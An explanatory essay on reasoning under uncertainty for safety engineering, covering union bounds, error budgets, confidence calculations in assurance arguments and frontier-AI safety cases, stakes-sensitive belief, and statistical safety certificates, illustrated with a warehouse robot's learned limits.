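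Having all the limits share one cause doesn't reduce the expected number of wrong limits, which is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 under every assumption in the table. Dependence changes only how the errors are distributed among robots. A robot with one wrong limit takes one corner too fast, and its other limits may still prevent an injury, but a robot with 200 wrong limits has no protection. Designers who fear a catastrophe might well prefer a 20% chance of some fault to a 0.1% chance, though those who care mainly about how many robots have any fault would choose the 0.1%.

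### Error budgets

The designers can also start with the total risk they would tolerate and divide it among the limits. If they want at most a 1% chance that any of the 200 limits is wrong, they can allow each one a 0.005% chance of error and accept it only once its probability of being correct reaches 99.995%. The total risk then stays within 1%, however the errors are related. Statisticians call this even split a Bonferroni correction, and many learning algorithms set the error levels for their estimates in the same way.

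The team can divide the allowed doubt unevenly, giving a smaller share to limits that are easy to test and a larger share to those that are hard to test. It can also keep separate budgets for different kinds of harm. For instance, it might allow a total doubt of 0.1% for the 40 limits that protect people and 2% for the 160 that protect goods. Split equally within each group, that is 0.0025% for each limit that protects people and 0.0125% for each that protects goods.

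An error budget avoids the lottery paradox. If the doubts about the accepted claims sum to less than 100%, there is some chance that all the claims are true, so they can't contradict one another. The claims about the 1,000 bolts don't meet this condition because the doubts about them sum to exactly 100%.

The drawback is that the standard for each claim depends on how many others the team accepts. With 2,000 limits and the same 1% budget, each would need a probability of 99.9995%. A team that adds limits late in a project must either find better evidence for the old ones or have kept part of the budget in reserve. Leitgeb's theory had a similar feature, which seemed arbitrary there. It makes more sense in a budget because the team now wants to rely on more claims at once, even though the evidence for the old limits hasn't changed.

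### How many claims before an author should expect an error?

James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens's *The Preface, the Lottery, and the Logic of Belief* (1999) keeps the rule that a person believes whatever has a probability of at least *t*, and uses the preface paradox to work out where *t* must lie. Suppose an author believes each of the *n* statements in her book. Each statement then has a probability of at most 1 − *t* of being false, so by the union bound the probability that at least one is false is at most *n*(1 − *t*). But she also believes that at least one is false, so this probability must be at least *t*. Therefore *t* ≤ *n*(1 − *t*), which rearranges to *t* ≤ *n*/(*n* + 1).

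An author who sincerely writes Wilder's preface for a book of 99 statements therefore has a threshold of at most 0.99. If she also won't believe that her ticket in a fair 50-ticket lottery will lose, her threshold must be above 0.98. Together, these attitudes place her threshold above 0.98 and at most 0.99, although she may never have thought of her beliefs in terms of numbers.

This result is less reassuring for the robot's designers than it looks. With a threshold of 0.999, they would need at least 999 limits before they could believe both that each one is correct and that at least one is wrong. They would need 6,905 if the errors are independent and each limit only just meets the threshold. They have only 200, which leaves them far from Wilder's position. The chance that their list contains a mistake is at most 20%, so they should not believe that it does, and their beliefs don't contradict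 each other. A team that waited for a contradiction before checking the combined risk would put a robot among people with a chance of a faulty limit as high as 20%, and would notice nothing wrong with its reasoning.

### Confidence in a safety case

The same arithmetic applies when engineers argue that a whole system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, have begun to consider them.

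A safety case is usually structured as a tree. The claim at the top, such as "the system is safe enough for this warehouse", rests on several subclaims, which rest on further subclaims and finally on evidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking these trees. Reviewers first check whether the argument is logically sound and try to defeat it with objections. They estimate their confidence in each claim, as a subjective probability, only after the argument has survived this review. Many steps have a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for the step to be valid, for example that the testers tested the same version of the software that the customer will receive.

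In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe the two methods they originally used to calculate confidence in a claim from confidence in its subclaims. The sum-of-doubts method adds the doubts about the subclaims and treats the total as the doubt about the claim. This is the union bound again, and it holds however the errors are related. The product method multiplies the confidences, which is correct if the subclaims are independent and the claim requires all of them.

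Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to a small fragment of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The fragment is the claim that if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this: monitoring detects every new attack within a day, the team revises the safety case within five days of detection, and the system goes offline within a day after the case fails. They assigned illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the evidence for these subclaims, and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 to the accompanying sideclaims. They gave 0.8 to a seventh component, the sideclaim for the step from the subclaims to the conclusion.

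The doubts sum to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0. The product method gives about 0.17, which they round to 0.2. Nobody would deploy the system on the basis of either figure, but the 0 is only a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out the developer meeting the deadline every time. The developer might also meet the deadline when a subclaim is false. For example, if detection takes two days and the revision three, the system can still be offline within a week.

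Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the whole fragment. Splitting the 5% doubt equally among seven components allows about 0.7% for each, so each needs a confidence of about 99.3%. The product method gives almost the same figure (99.27% instead of 99.29%) because the two methods nearly agree when doubts are small. Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to reach 99.3% for any of these claims, which depend on how people and organizations will behave in a crisis. The fragment is also only part of a much larger case, and 95% may be too low for a serious hazard. Even to reach 95%, a case with 100 components would need 99.95% for each by the same calculation.

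Barrett and colleagues' derivation of the sum of doubts contains a mistake. They state that the chance of at least one false claim equals the sum of the doubts if the errors are mutually independent, but this is true only if the errors are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can occur together. Two independent claims with doubts of 10% each have a combined doubt of 19%, which would rise to 20% only if the errors were mutually exclusive. Their own results illustrate this, since the two methods would have given the same answer if independence made the sum exact. The mistake does not affect their numbers, because the inequality they then use is correct. But they also list independence among the assumptions behind the sum-of-doubts bound, which does not require it. A reader who believed them might avoid the method when claims share a team, a budget or a sensor, which is when a method that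 doesn't assume independence is most useful.

With both methods, adding another uncertain claim always reduces the result, so a more thorough case tends to get a lower score, as Barrett and colleagues observe. The lower score is appropriate if the new claim states an assumption the argument already depended on, because the doubt was there before anyone wrote it down. It is a defect if a team splits one claim into ten smaller, better-supported ones and the reviewers give each part as much doubt as they once gave the whole.

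### Arguments that support each other

By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby had stopped recommending either method for general use. Both methods give very low confidence at the top of a large tree, and both largely ignore why an argument has several subclaims. Sometimes the argument needs every subclaim, but sometimes a second subclaim is there to make up for weaknesses in the first.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team that wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that should never run but that a fault might trigger. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%. Multiplying these gives 85.5%, so adding the second check appears to lower confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby instead ask which concerns each check eliminates. If the two methods miss faults independently, the remaining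 doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, and the confidence is 99.5%.

That gain depends entirely on the two checks being independent. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore state this assumption as a sideclaim and multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in it. If the team is only 90% sure that the checks are diverse enough, the overall confidence falls to just under 90%, which is less than testing gave alone. This figure is conservative because the calculation counts the tests as worthless if the diversity claim is false. They also show how much dependence can matter when the evidence is weak. Two subclaims at 49% each give a combined confidence of 74% if they are independent, but the true value could be anywhere from 49%, if they cover the same concerns, to 98%, if they cover entirely different ones.

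They compare several calculations for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Calculation | Relation between the subclaims | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All needed, related in any way | 0.55 |
| Product of confidences | All needed, independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | Each builds on the one before | 0.761 |
| Average | Each covers a separate case of equal weight | 0.85 |
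| Highest confidence | One covers everything the others cover | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | Each addresses the same concerns independently | 0.997 |

The conditional chain also uses the confidence in each subclaim given that the earlier ones are true, set at 0.89 and 0.95. With the same three original numbers, the resulting doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150. A reviewer should therefore spend at least as much time on how the subclaims are related as on whether confidence in one of them should be 0.85 or 0.9.

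Average confidence doesn't show how doubt accumulates across claims. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system with 60% of its risk from one hazard, 30% from a second and 10% from everything else, and confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% that the system handles them. The weighted average, 90.5%, is the probability that the system copes if exactly one of the three situations will arise and the weights are their probabilities. The probability that it handles all three can't exceed the lowest figure, 80%. The average confidence in the robot's 200 limits is 99.9%, and it would be the same for one limit or 2,000. A robot that passes every shelf and corner each day needs all its limits to be correct, and the average doesn't measure the probability of that.

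The new method still gives low confidence in the AI example. Detection, revision and removal happen in sequence, and Barrett and colleagues defined each later subclaim on the assumption that the earlier steps had worked. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore conclude that multiplying the confidence in each step is exactly right here. After including the sideclaims on the evidence, they multiply 48%, 81% and 56% to get 21.8%. They leave out the seventh component, which would bring the result back to about 17%. The result is low because the inputs are low. To raise it, the developer would have to improve monitoring, take the system offline more reliably, or add a second safeguard that works when the first one fails.

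### Do the numbers help?

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway doubt that such numbers can be trusted. In a 2016 NASA report, they examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and altered the inventors' own examples until the methods gave implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby, who discuss the criticism at length, accept much of it for other methods but argue that it doesn't apply to their own.

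One of the altered examples has 19 subclaims with high confidence and one with very low confidence. Many methods, including most of Bloomfield and Rushby's new ones, still give high confidence in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that reviewers would already have rejected the weak subclaim when they checked whether the argument was sound. This answer works if the weak subclaim is at 5%, but it is less convincing at 70%, because a tired reviewer might accept the subclaim as probably true. With the other 19 at 99%, the average is 97.6%, whereas the product is 58% and the sum-of-doubts method gives 51%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping the two older methods as a supplement because they are so sensitive to a single weak claim.

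Average confidence also depends on how someone divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Dividing the first into ten parts, each rated at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, arguing that a real argument divides naturally and that a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. Their weighted formula offers a better answer. If the first subclaim carried half the weight, each of its ten parts should carry a twentieth, and the average stays at 72.5% however finely someone divides it.

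In the most worrying example, a system is safe if its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list and the list is complete. With one of the twelve methods, when confidence in the list's completeness fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence in the sideclaim, which here is that the list is complete, so their result would fall from 89.9% to 0.009%.

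These replies deal with the particular examples, but Graydon and Holloway worry more generally that a number suggests precision that nobody has. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this can be dangerous. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously concerned about how the space shuttle's seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that left out much of this uncertainty. Words can also mislead, as when officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, few surveyed practitioners show much enthusiasm for numerical methods.

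The numbers seem most useful for comparisons, such as finding which claim contributes the most doubt or where another month of testing would help most. These comparisons can still be useful when the inputs have fairly large errors. A claim that the whole case reaches 95% is much more sensitive to error, because it requires seven or more judgements to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. Barrett and colleagues suggest getting such judgements from several language models acting as a panel of experts. This would make the procedure easier to repeat, but the estimates could still all be wrong in the same direction.

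Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers keep a rough count of the remaining doubts, even without numbers for their risk. They may ignore a doubt if its risk is negligible even when many similar doubts occur together. Other doubts are minor individually but could matter in large numbers, such as warnings from an automated checker that a person has reviewed and dismissed. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten of these might be acceptable but not a hundred. The argument proceeds as if the doubts were absent, but somebody remains responsible for how many there are.

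### Safety cases for training AI models

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This documentation would "ideally" rise to the level of a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

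*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, summarizes the operating rules, which rely on people who look for flaws. A second member of staff writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. The warehouse planner has no equivalent of that last rule. The rule works only if someone has recorded which runs depend on which assumptions.

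Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is more pessimistic. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Because the pressure to continue is strong, he expects companies to carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. If he is right, the problem arises before any doubts are added, because at least one necessary premise has a doubt that nobody can estimate. The union bound still applies, but that doubt could be as high as 100%, so the bound would guarantee no confidence in the conclusion even if a developer had established the other six of seven necessary premises to 99.3% each.

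## When is it rational to reason as if a probable claim were certain?

An error budget keeps the total doubt below a figure that somebody has to choose. A 1% chance of a mistake may be tolerable if the mistake would scratch a pallet, but not if it would crush somebody's foot. Whether a team may treat a limit as certain therefore depends partly on what would happen if the limit were wrong.

### The same sandwich for two guests

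Ross and Schroeder compare two cases. In both, Hannah has put three sandwiches in the refrigerator and told Sarah that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna in the middle and the almond butter on the right. In the first, Sarah's friend Almira, who has no allergies, asks for almond butter, and Sarah offers her the sandwich on the right. In the second, Sarah's nephew Algernon would slightly prefer almond butter to tuna, but peanut butter would kill him. Sarah can see which sandwich is the tuna but can't tell the other two apart by looking, so she gives him the tuna.

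Sarah seems to act sensibly both times, although she has the same evidence about the sandwich on the right, Hannah's word. If Hannah mixed up the two nut butters, Almira gets a sandwich she didn't ask for, but Algernon would have died. A fixed threshold can't account for both decisions, because any threshold low enough to let Sarah rely on Hannah's word for Almira also lets her rely on it for Algernon.

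### The stakes test

Suppose that you can either rely on a claim or choose a fallback that doesn't depend on it, as Sarah can with the tuna. Compared with the fallback, relying on the claim gains *g* if the claim is true and loses *L* if it is false. If the doubt is *d*, relying on the claim gains (1 − *d*)*g* − *dL* on average. This is positive when *dL* < (1 − *d*)*g*, which rearranges to

*d* < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

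If Almira prefers almond butter to tuna as much as she prefers tuna to peanut butter, *g* equals *L*, and Sarah can tolerate any doubt below 50%. If Algernon's death would be ten million times as bad as his having to eat tuna, the doubt must be below about one in ten million, and few people's memory of where they put a sandwich is that reliable.

It is rational to treat a learned limit that is 99.9% certain as fully certain only if the loss when the limit is wrong is less than 999 times the gain when it is right. If a warehouse robot saves 2 cents' worth of time by taking a corner at the learned speed limit instead of slowing down further, the loss must be less than $19.98.

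| Probability that the limit is correct | Loss must be less than | With a gain of 2 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 times the gain | $1.98 |
| 99.9% | 999 times the gain | $19.98 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 times the gain | $199.98 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 times the gain | $19,999.98 |

The loss here is the average loss per trip if the limit is wrong. At 99.9%, a limit would probably pass if the loss were a scraped carton on every trip, but not if it were a broken ankle. But a limit that is too high might injure someone on only one trip in 10,000. If the designers put the cost of an injury at $100,000, the average loss is $10 a trip, and the limit passes. The test therefore allows a warehouse to risk injuring people to save seconds, if the injuries are rare enough and the designers set their cost low enough. A team that finds this unacceptable also needs an absolute cap on the chance of injury, such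 as an error budget for the limits that protect people.

The team may also be unsure of the stakes. If Sarah doesn't know whether her guest has an allergy, and one guest in 1,000 would die from peanut butter, the average loss is about 10,000 times the gain, so she can tolerate about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The fallback is rarely certain to be safe either. For example, Hannah may have used the same knife for all three sandwiches. If Sarah counted a death as infinitely bad, she couldn't rely on any claim whose falsehood might kill Algernon, so she would have no grounds for giving him the tuna.

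A third option is often to check the claim. Sarah could phone Hannah, and the robot's designers could spend an afternoon testing the corner. A check that always gives the right answer preserves the gain if the claim is true and avoids the loss if it is false, so it saves *dL* on average compared with relying on the claim. With a doubt of 0.001 and a loss of $50,000, the check is worth up to $50.

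### Ten claims that pass and a plan that fails

Suppose a delivery relies on ten learned limits. Compared with not making the delivery, the warehouse gains $1 if all ten are correct and loses $99 if any is wrong. The stakes test allows a doubt of up to 1%, so each limit passes with a doubt of 0.5%. But by the union bound, the doubt about the whole delivery can be as high as 5% (4.9% if the errors are independent). At 5%, the warehouse loses an average of $4 (0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $99 = −$4).

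The designers can miss this loss if they test the limits one at a time. By the time they reach the tenth, they already treat the other nine as certain, so they calculate a gain of 50 cents (0.995 × $1 − 0.005 × $99) and treat the tenth as certain too. They would get the same result for any of the ten. To avoid the mistake, they have to compare the total doubt about everything the delivery relies on with the 1% tolerance, which two such limits would use up.

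Testing claims separately is sound if each has its own gain and its own loss. Suppose the robot passes ten corners, and each gains $1 if its limit is correct and costs $99 if it is wrong, whatever happens at the others. Each corner is then worth 50 cents on average, and all ten are worth $5 however the errors are related, because averages add up. The chance of at least one collision may still be 5%, but the warehouse collects up to ten gains for taking that risk. Safety cases usually don't work this way, because the developer gets a single gain, deploying the system, by relying on many claims.

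### Does Sarah still believe Hannah?

Philosophers disagree about whether Sarah, when she gives Algernon the tuna, has stopped believing that the almond butter is on the right or still believes it but declines to rely on it.

Brian Weatherson's 2005 theory, which *Belief* (Weatherson 2024) restates and revises, makes the stakes test a test of what somebody believes. On this theory, you believe a claim if your credence in it is above one half and taking it as given would not change your answers to the questions that interest you, including which option is best. If Sarah took Hannah's word as given, she would prefer to give Algernon the sandwich on the right, so she doesn't believe it while feeding him, though she does while feeding Almira.

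Ross and Schroeder object that this makes beliefs come and go for the wrong reasons. Say Sarah is eating alone, and she moderately prefers almond butter to tuna and equally prefers tuna to peanut butter. If the first preference fades, the possible gain from choosing the sandwich on the right shrinks, while the loss if it is peanut butter stays the same. Once the gain is a thousandth of the loss, she can tolerate only about 0.1% doubt. With any more, she no longer counts as believing that the almond butter is on the right, even though she has learned nothing new about the refrigerator. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. On Weatherson's original theory, she would stop believing it as soon as somebody offered her the bet.

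The theory also counted people as believing claims too easily when nothing was at stake. Weatherson now concedes this and gives the example of someone idly watching a stream who has a credence of two thirds that the next roll of a die will be 4 or lower. Taking that as given would change none of her current decisions, so on the old theory she believed it. The revised theory also requires that she would take the claim for granted in at least one possible decision, and nobody would ignore the chance of a 5 or a 6. Similarly, a safety team that judged limits only by their current stakes could accept almost any guess about a corridor that no robot uses, and a colleague might later plan a route through it.

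According to Ross and Schroeder, belief is instead a default disposition to treat a claim as true, which people override when they have the consequences of a mistake in mind. Stella therefore still believes that steel is stronger when she refuses the bet. They argue that this saves effort, because she doesn't have to give up the belief when the stakes rise and form it again when they fall.

Weatherson replies that this makes Stella incoherent. She believes that steel is stronger and that, if it is, the bet will win her a penny with no downside. She wants the penny but refuses the bet. Weatherson finds this harder to accept than her temporarily losing a belief about steel. Both sides agree that she should refuse, so an engineer's choice between the two theories puts no lives at risk.

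The difference matters more when building a planner. A planner that followed Weatherson would check the stakes in every decision before taking a limit for granted. One that followed Ross and Schroeder would take limits for granted until something triggered an override, which requires less computation but depends on a reliable trigger. For example, if nobody has told Sarah about Algernon's allergy, she won't have in mind the harm a mistake could do, and she will keep her default assumption.

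People may also be slow to reconsider. Schroeder (2017), in *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*, cites Arie Kruglanski's work on what he calls "seizing and freezing". People who form a belief in one situation tend to keep it in a new situation where others would not form it. A team that accepted a speed limit while the robot worked alone at night may similarly keep it when the robot starts working among people during the day.

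Weatherson describes a character, Stubbie, who navigates by a Melbourne street directory even when hiking, although he knows it leaves out many trails. Weatherson thinks Stubbie really believes what his map shows and is irrational to keep using it. The warehouse planner is in a worse position than Stubbie, because it uses the same 200 limits for every task and has no information about which tasks they don't suit.

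### A guaranteed loss on the Ferris wheel

Letting the stakes decide what to treat as certain can also cost money. In Schroeder's example, adapted from an argument by the philosopher Baron Reed, Sam rides a Ferris wheel with a constant credence of 0.98 that her seatbelt would hold her if she leaned out. At the top, where a fall would kill her, she treats the claim as merely probable, so she pays 2 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the belt would not hold. At the bottom, where she would fall only four feet, she treats the claim as true. A bet that pays $1 if the belt would hold now looks like a sure win, so she pays 99 cents for it. She has spent $1.01 on two bets that together pay exactly $1.

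Schroeder points out that not every theory has this result. If people always act on their credences and "belief" is only a label for a high enough credence, as on Weatherson's original theory, Sam would refuse to pay 99 cents for the second bet. But she would still expect that at the top of the wheel she would give up a belief she now considers true. Schroeder thinks stable beliefs, such as those in his account with Ross, avoid this second problem. It is less clear that they keep Sam from losing a penny. If she believes throughout that the belt would hold, but relies on this only at the bottom, she might still buy both bets.

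Sam loses the penny by using a promoted claim to price a bet on that same claim. Insurance raises the same difficulty. Staffel notes that when you are deciding whether to buy travel insurance, you shouldn't take for granted that you won't have an accident on holiday, however unlikely one may be. A safety team's equivalent of insurance is a backup. If the designers treat a stopping distance as certain, a second sensor that helps only when the distance is wrong appears worthless, and so does further testing of the distance. They may reasonably treat the distance as certain when planning a delivery, but they need to take their original doubt about it into account when deciding whether to buy the sensor.

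### Certainty within a context

In *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013), Roger Clarke argues instead that credences themselves vary with context, and that to believe a claim is to have a credence of 1 in it in the current context. On his account, Sarah's credence in what Hannah told her is 1 while she is serving Almira and lower while she is serving Algernon. In Clarke and Staffel's *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), Clarke compares belief to a circle and credence to an ellipse because he considers belief a special case of credence. Daniel Greco also identifies belief with a credence of 1 that can change between contexts.

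This account easily preserves conjunction closure, because claims that each have probability 1 also have joint probability 1. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* acknowledges that equating belief with certainty can seem to solve the lottery and preface paradoxes. But the equation threatens to imply that people have almost no beliefs, and the paper rejects Clarke's use of context to avoid that consequence.

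Clarke's account also fits engineering practice fairly well. A context might be a single run of the planner, in which all 200 limits have a probability of 1, while the designers keep the 99.9% figure in their records. The danger is that nothing inside the context shows when to leave it. For the delivery that relies on ten limits, the joint probability is 1 within the run but may be only 95% outside it. The designers therefore have to apply the stakes test before the run starts, using the doubts in their records and the whole set of limits they are about to treat as certain.

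Some philosophers argue that stakes should not affect what we believe, because only evidence should. They usually compare the case to Pascal's wager, since the rewards of believing in God are not evidence that God exists. This objection has much less force against a team that knowingly *accepts* a limit for a particular job, because acceptance is a practical decision. When the team shares its results, though, a colleague who sees only the word "accepted" may take a limit that was good enough for a robot that carries cushions and use it for one that carries acid. The record should therefore also state the limit's probability and the job it was accepted for.

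### Staffel's puzzle

Limited time and attention force people to take uncertain claims for granted, but doing so properly can be hard work. In Staffel's tennis example, ruling out Los Angeles changed the chance of rain from 0.772 to 0.8. The difference affects only a narrow range of decisions. A policy that pays $100 if it rains is worth $77.20 by the exact figure and $80 by the simplified one. If it costs $79, you would buy it based on the simplified figure and lose $1.80 on average. At any price below $77.20 or above $80, you would make the same choice with either figure.

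To get 0.8, you have to raise the credences for New York and Boston from 0.48 to 0.5 each. Staffel calls this adjustment pseudo-conditionalization. In ordinary conditionalization, when you learn that a claim *p* is true, you divide your credence in "*x* and *p*" by your credence in *p* to get your new credence in *x*. Pseudo-conditionalization uses the same formula, but you set a possibility aside without having learned that it is false.

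With three cities, the adjustment takes two divisions by 0.96. But the location of the match may also affect how likely you are to need a hotel, meet your cousin or miss work on Monday. All these credences should change when you rule out Los Angeles, and change back when you take it seriously again. In 1990, the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that calculating probabilities in a network of connected claims is, in general, NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Staffel also cites psychological experiments in which people only roughly approximate conditionalization.

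If beliefs exist to make reasoning easier, managing them can't require a procedure as demanding as pseudo-conditionalization. Staffel compares such a requirement to a university giving students bicycles to cross campus faster, then forbidding them to ride faster than they could walk. She concludes that people don't pseudo-conditionalize and that no rule of rationality requires them to.

People presumably use shortcuts instead. Suppose you drop Los Angeles but leave the other two credences at 0.48. The chance of rain is then 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9, or 0.768, which is closer to the exact 0.772 than the properly adjusted 0.8 is. This is luck, because rain happens to be unlikely in the city you left out. The same shortcut gives 0.192 for the chance of no rain, when the exact figure is 0.228, so your two answers add up to 0.96 instead of 1.

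Staffel argues that such inconsistencies usually do little harm, because people mostly take for granted claims that are already very probable, and a small change in one credence requires only small changes in the others. This is reassuring for one limit with a 0.001 chance of being wrong, but less so for the warehouse robot. When its designers treat all 200 limits as certain, the probability that all of them are correct rises from about 0.82 to 1 if the errors are independent, and possibly from as little as 0.8 if they are not.

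### Beliefs about what influences what

How hard it is to adjust credences depends on how the claims are connected. If errors in the robot's limits are independent, treating one limit as certain doesn't change the probabilities of the others. But if 20 limits came from the same laser scanner, treating one as certain makes it more likely that the scanner was working properly, which raises the probability of the other 19.

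Kinney's reply to Staffel relies on beliefs about such connections to make the adjustment tractable. The textbook section *Belief Networks* shows why information about influences can save so much work. A belief network is a diagram in which arrows lead to each variable from the variables that directly influence it, called its parents. The joint probability is then a product in which each variable depends only on its parents:

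P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

A full description of 200 limits that may each be right or wrong needs 2²⁰⁰ − 1 probabilities. A Bayesian network in which each limit has at most three parents needs at most 1,600, because each limit needs one probability for each combination of its parents' states, and there are at most eight combinations.

Probabilities can be hard to calculate even in a network of claims that is short to describe. Cooper's hardest cases are networks in which claims are connected by more than one path and few of their values are known. Calculations are easier when there is at most one path between any two claims, or when many values are known. The second condition supports the idea that treating claims as certain simplifies reasoning.

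For a safety team, the influences that Kinney's model takes for granted may be at least as uncertain as the limits. Suppose the designers leave the scanner out of their network because they believe it has no effect on errors in the limits. They can then adjust one limit without changing the others. But they would be treating the independence of the errors as certain, along with the limits themselves, and so ruling out the possibility that a badly calibrated scanner made 20 limits wrong at once.

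### What a machine saves by promotion

Ross and Schroeder say that people with infinite cognitive resources would not need outright belief, since they could reason from their credences alone. A machine's resources are finite, but it can easily store 200 probabilities and retrieve them exactly. If it has the probabilities, the main reason left to treat the limits as certain is to save computation, and its designers can compare that saving with the risk.

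Designers can also let the planner treat a limit as true while recording their doubt about it, just as a lawyer can accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent while believing that he is guilty. Alexander Dinges argues that high credences can simplify reasoning just as beliefs do, because people with a high credence in a claim also tend to treat it as true. Palmira, in *Reasoning simplifying attitudes*, replies that reasoning becomes simpler only when someone represents the claim as true, which acceptance does and a high credence does not.

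In the earlier corner example, the robot saves 2 cents by relying on a speed limit with a doubt of 0.001. Suppose the robot loses an average of $40 a trip if the limit is wrong. By the stakes test, it should take the slower option. A planner that treats the limit as certain will take the corner at speed and lose about 2 cents a trip on average, since the expected damage is 4 cents and the expected saving is just under 2. If a second calculation, for the case where the limit is wrong, costs a hundredth of a cent, it is worth about 200 times its price. If the loss were only $15, the planner would take the corner at speed with or without the second calculation, so the calculation would be wasted.

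Calculating every case soon becomes too expensive. Thirty uncertain limits have about a billion combinations, which would cost about $107,000 for a single plan at a hundredth of a cent each. If each limit has a 0.001 chance of being wrong and any error costs $40, the expected damage from all 30 is at most $1.20, so spending $107,000 to avoid it would be absurd. This justifies not calculating every combination, but it doesn't justify ignoring the chances of error, because adding up all 30 takes only 29 additions.

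A machine could also give each doubt a rough grade instead of an exact probability. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) describes a system that reasons with approximate probabilities and is tractable whenever the underlying logical problem is. It resembles a scheme by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which each grade corresponds roughly to an order of magnitude. Such grades distinguish a doubt of one in a thousand from one in a million, but they are poor at showing how doubts add up. In a scheme like Spohn's, the grade for "at least one of these limits is wrong" is the grade of the most doubtful limit. Two hundred limits, each with a doubt of one in a thousand, would together get the grade for one in a thousand, although the chance that at least one is wrong may be 20%.

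For many planning problems, it would work better to reason as if every limit were correct but add a charge to a route's cost for each limit it relies on. The charge is the probability that the limit is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is. Using the corner saves 2 cents, and the charge for it is 4 cents if the loss is $40 and 1.5 cents if the loss is $15. The planner would avoid the corner in the first case and use it in the second, without a separate calculation for each possible error. A route that relies on all 200 limits would take 200 multiplications. If the losses add up, the sum of the charges is the exact expected loss, however the errors are related.

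Separate penalties for possible errors misstate the risk when the harm from one error depends on another. For example, the robot may hit somebody only if the stopping distances for its laser scanner and its camera are both wrong. Penalizing each separately would exaggerate the risk if the errors are independent, while penalizing neither would leave out the chance that both distances are wrong. The planner needs the joint probability of the two errors, so it has to track four cases for this pair. It can still use simple penalties for the other 198 limits.

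## What does a statistical safety certificate promise?

Error budgets, charges on routes and the stakes test all need a figure for how likely a limit is to be wrong. For a learned limit, that figure often comes from a statistical certificate, which someone obtains by testing or fitting the limit on a random sample of cases. The usual kind of guarantee has the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and it nests one probability inside another:

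Pr over samples (violation rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The violation rate ε is how often the system may break its limit on fresh cases, and the certificate failure chance δ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the certificate wrong. With ε at 1% and δ at one in a million, the team can be almost sure that the system breaks its limit on no more than 1% of fresh cases, though the actual rate may well be that high.

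### Counting clean trials

The simplest certificate comes from a run of tests without a failure. The documentation for the Python library `reliability` gives the example of a manufacturer that wants to show, with 95% confidence, that 99.9% of a batch of LEDs will last a million on/off cycles. The test uses up most of an LED's life, so the manufacturer can't test the whole batch. It must test 2,995 LEDs, and all of them must survive.

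If a system violates its limit in a fraction ε of cases, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent trials is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this chance first falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. A system with a violation rate of 0.1% or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a violation.

For small ε, the required number of trials is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε, or about 3/ε at 95% confidence. At that confidence, *n* trials without a violation support a violation rate below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular complication still can't rule out a rate of 1%.

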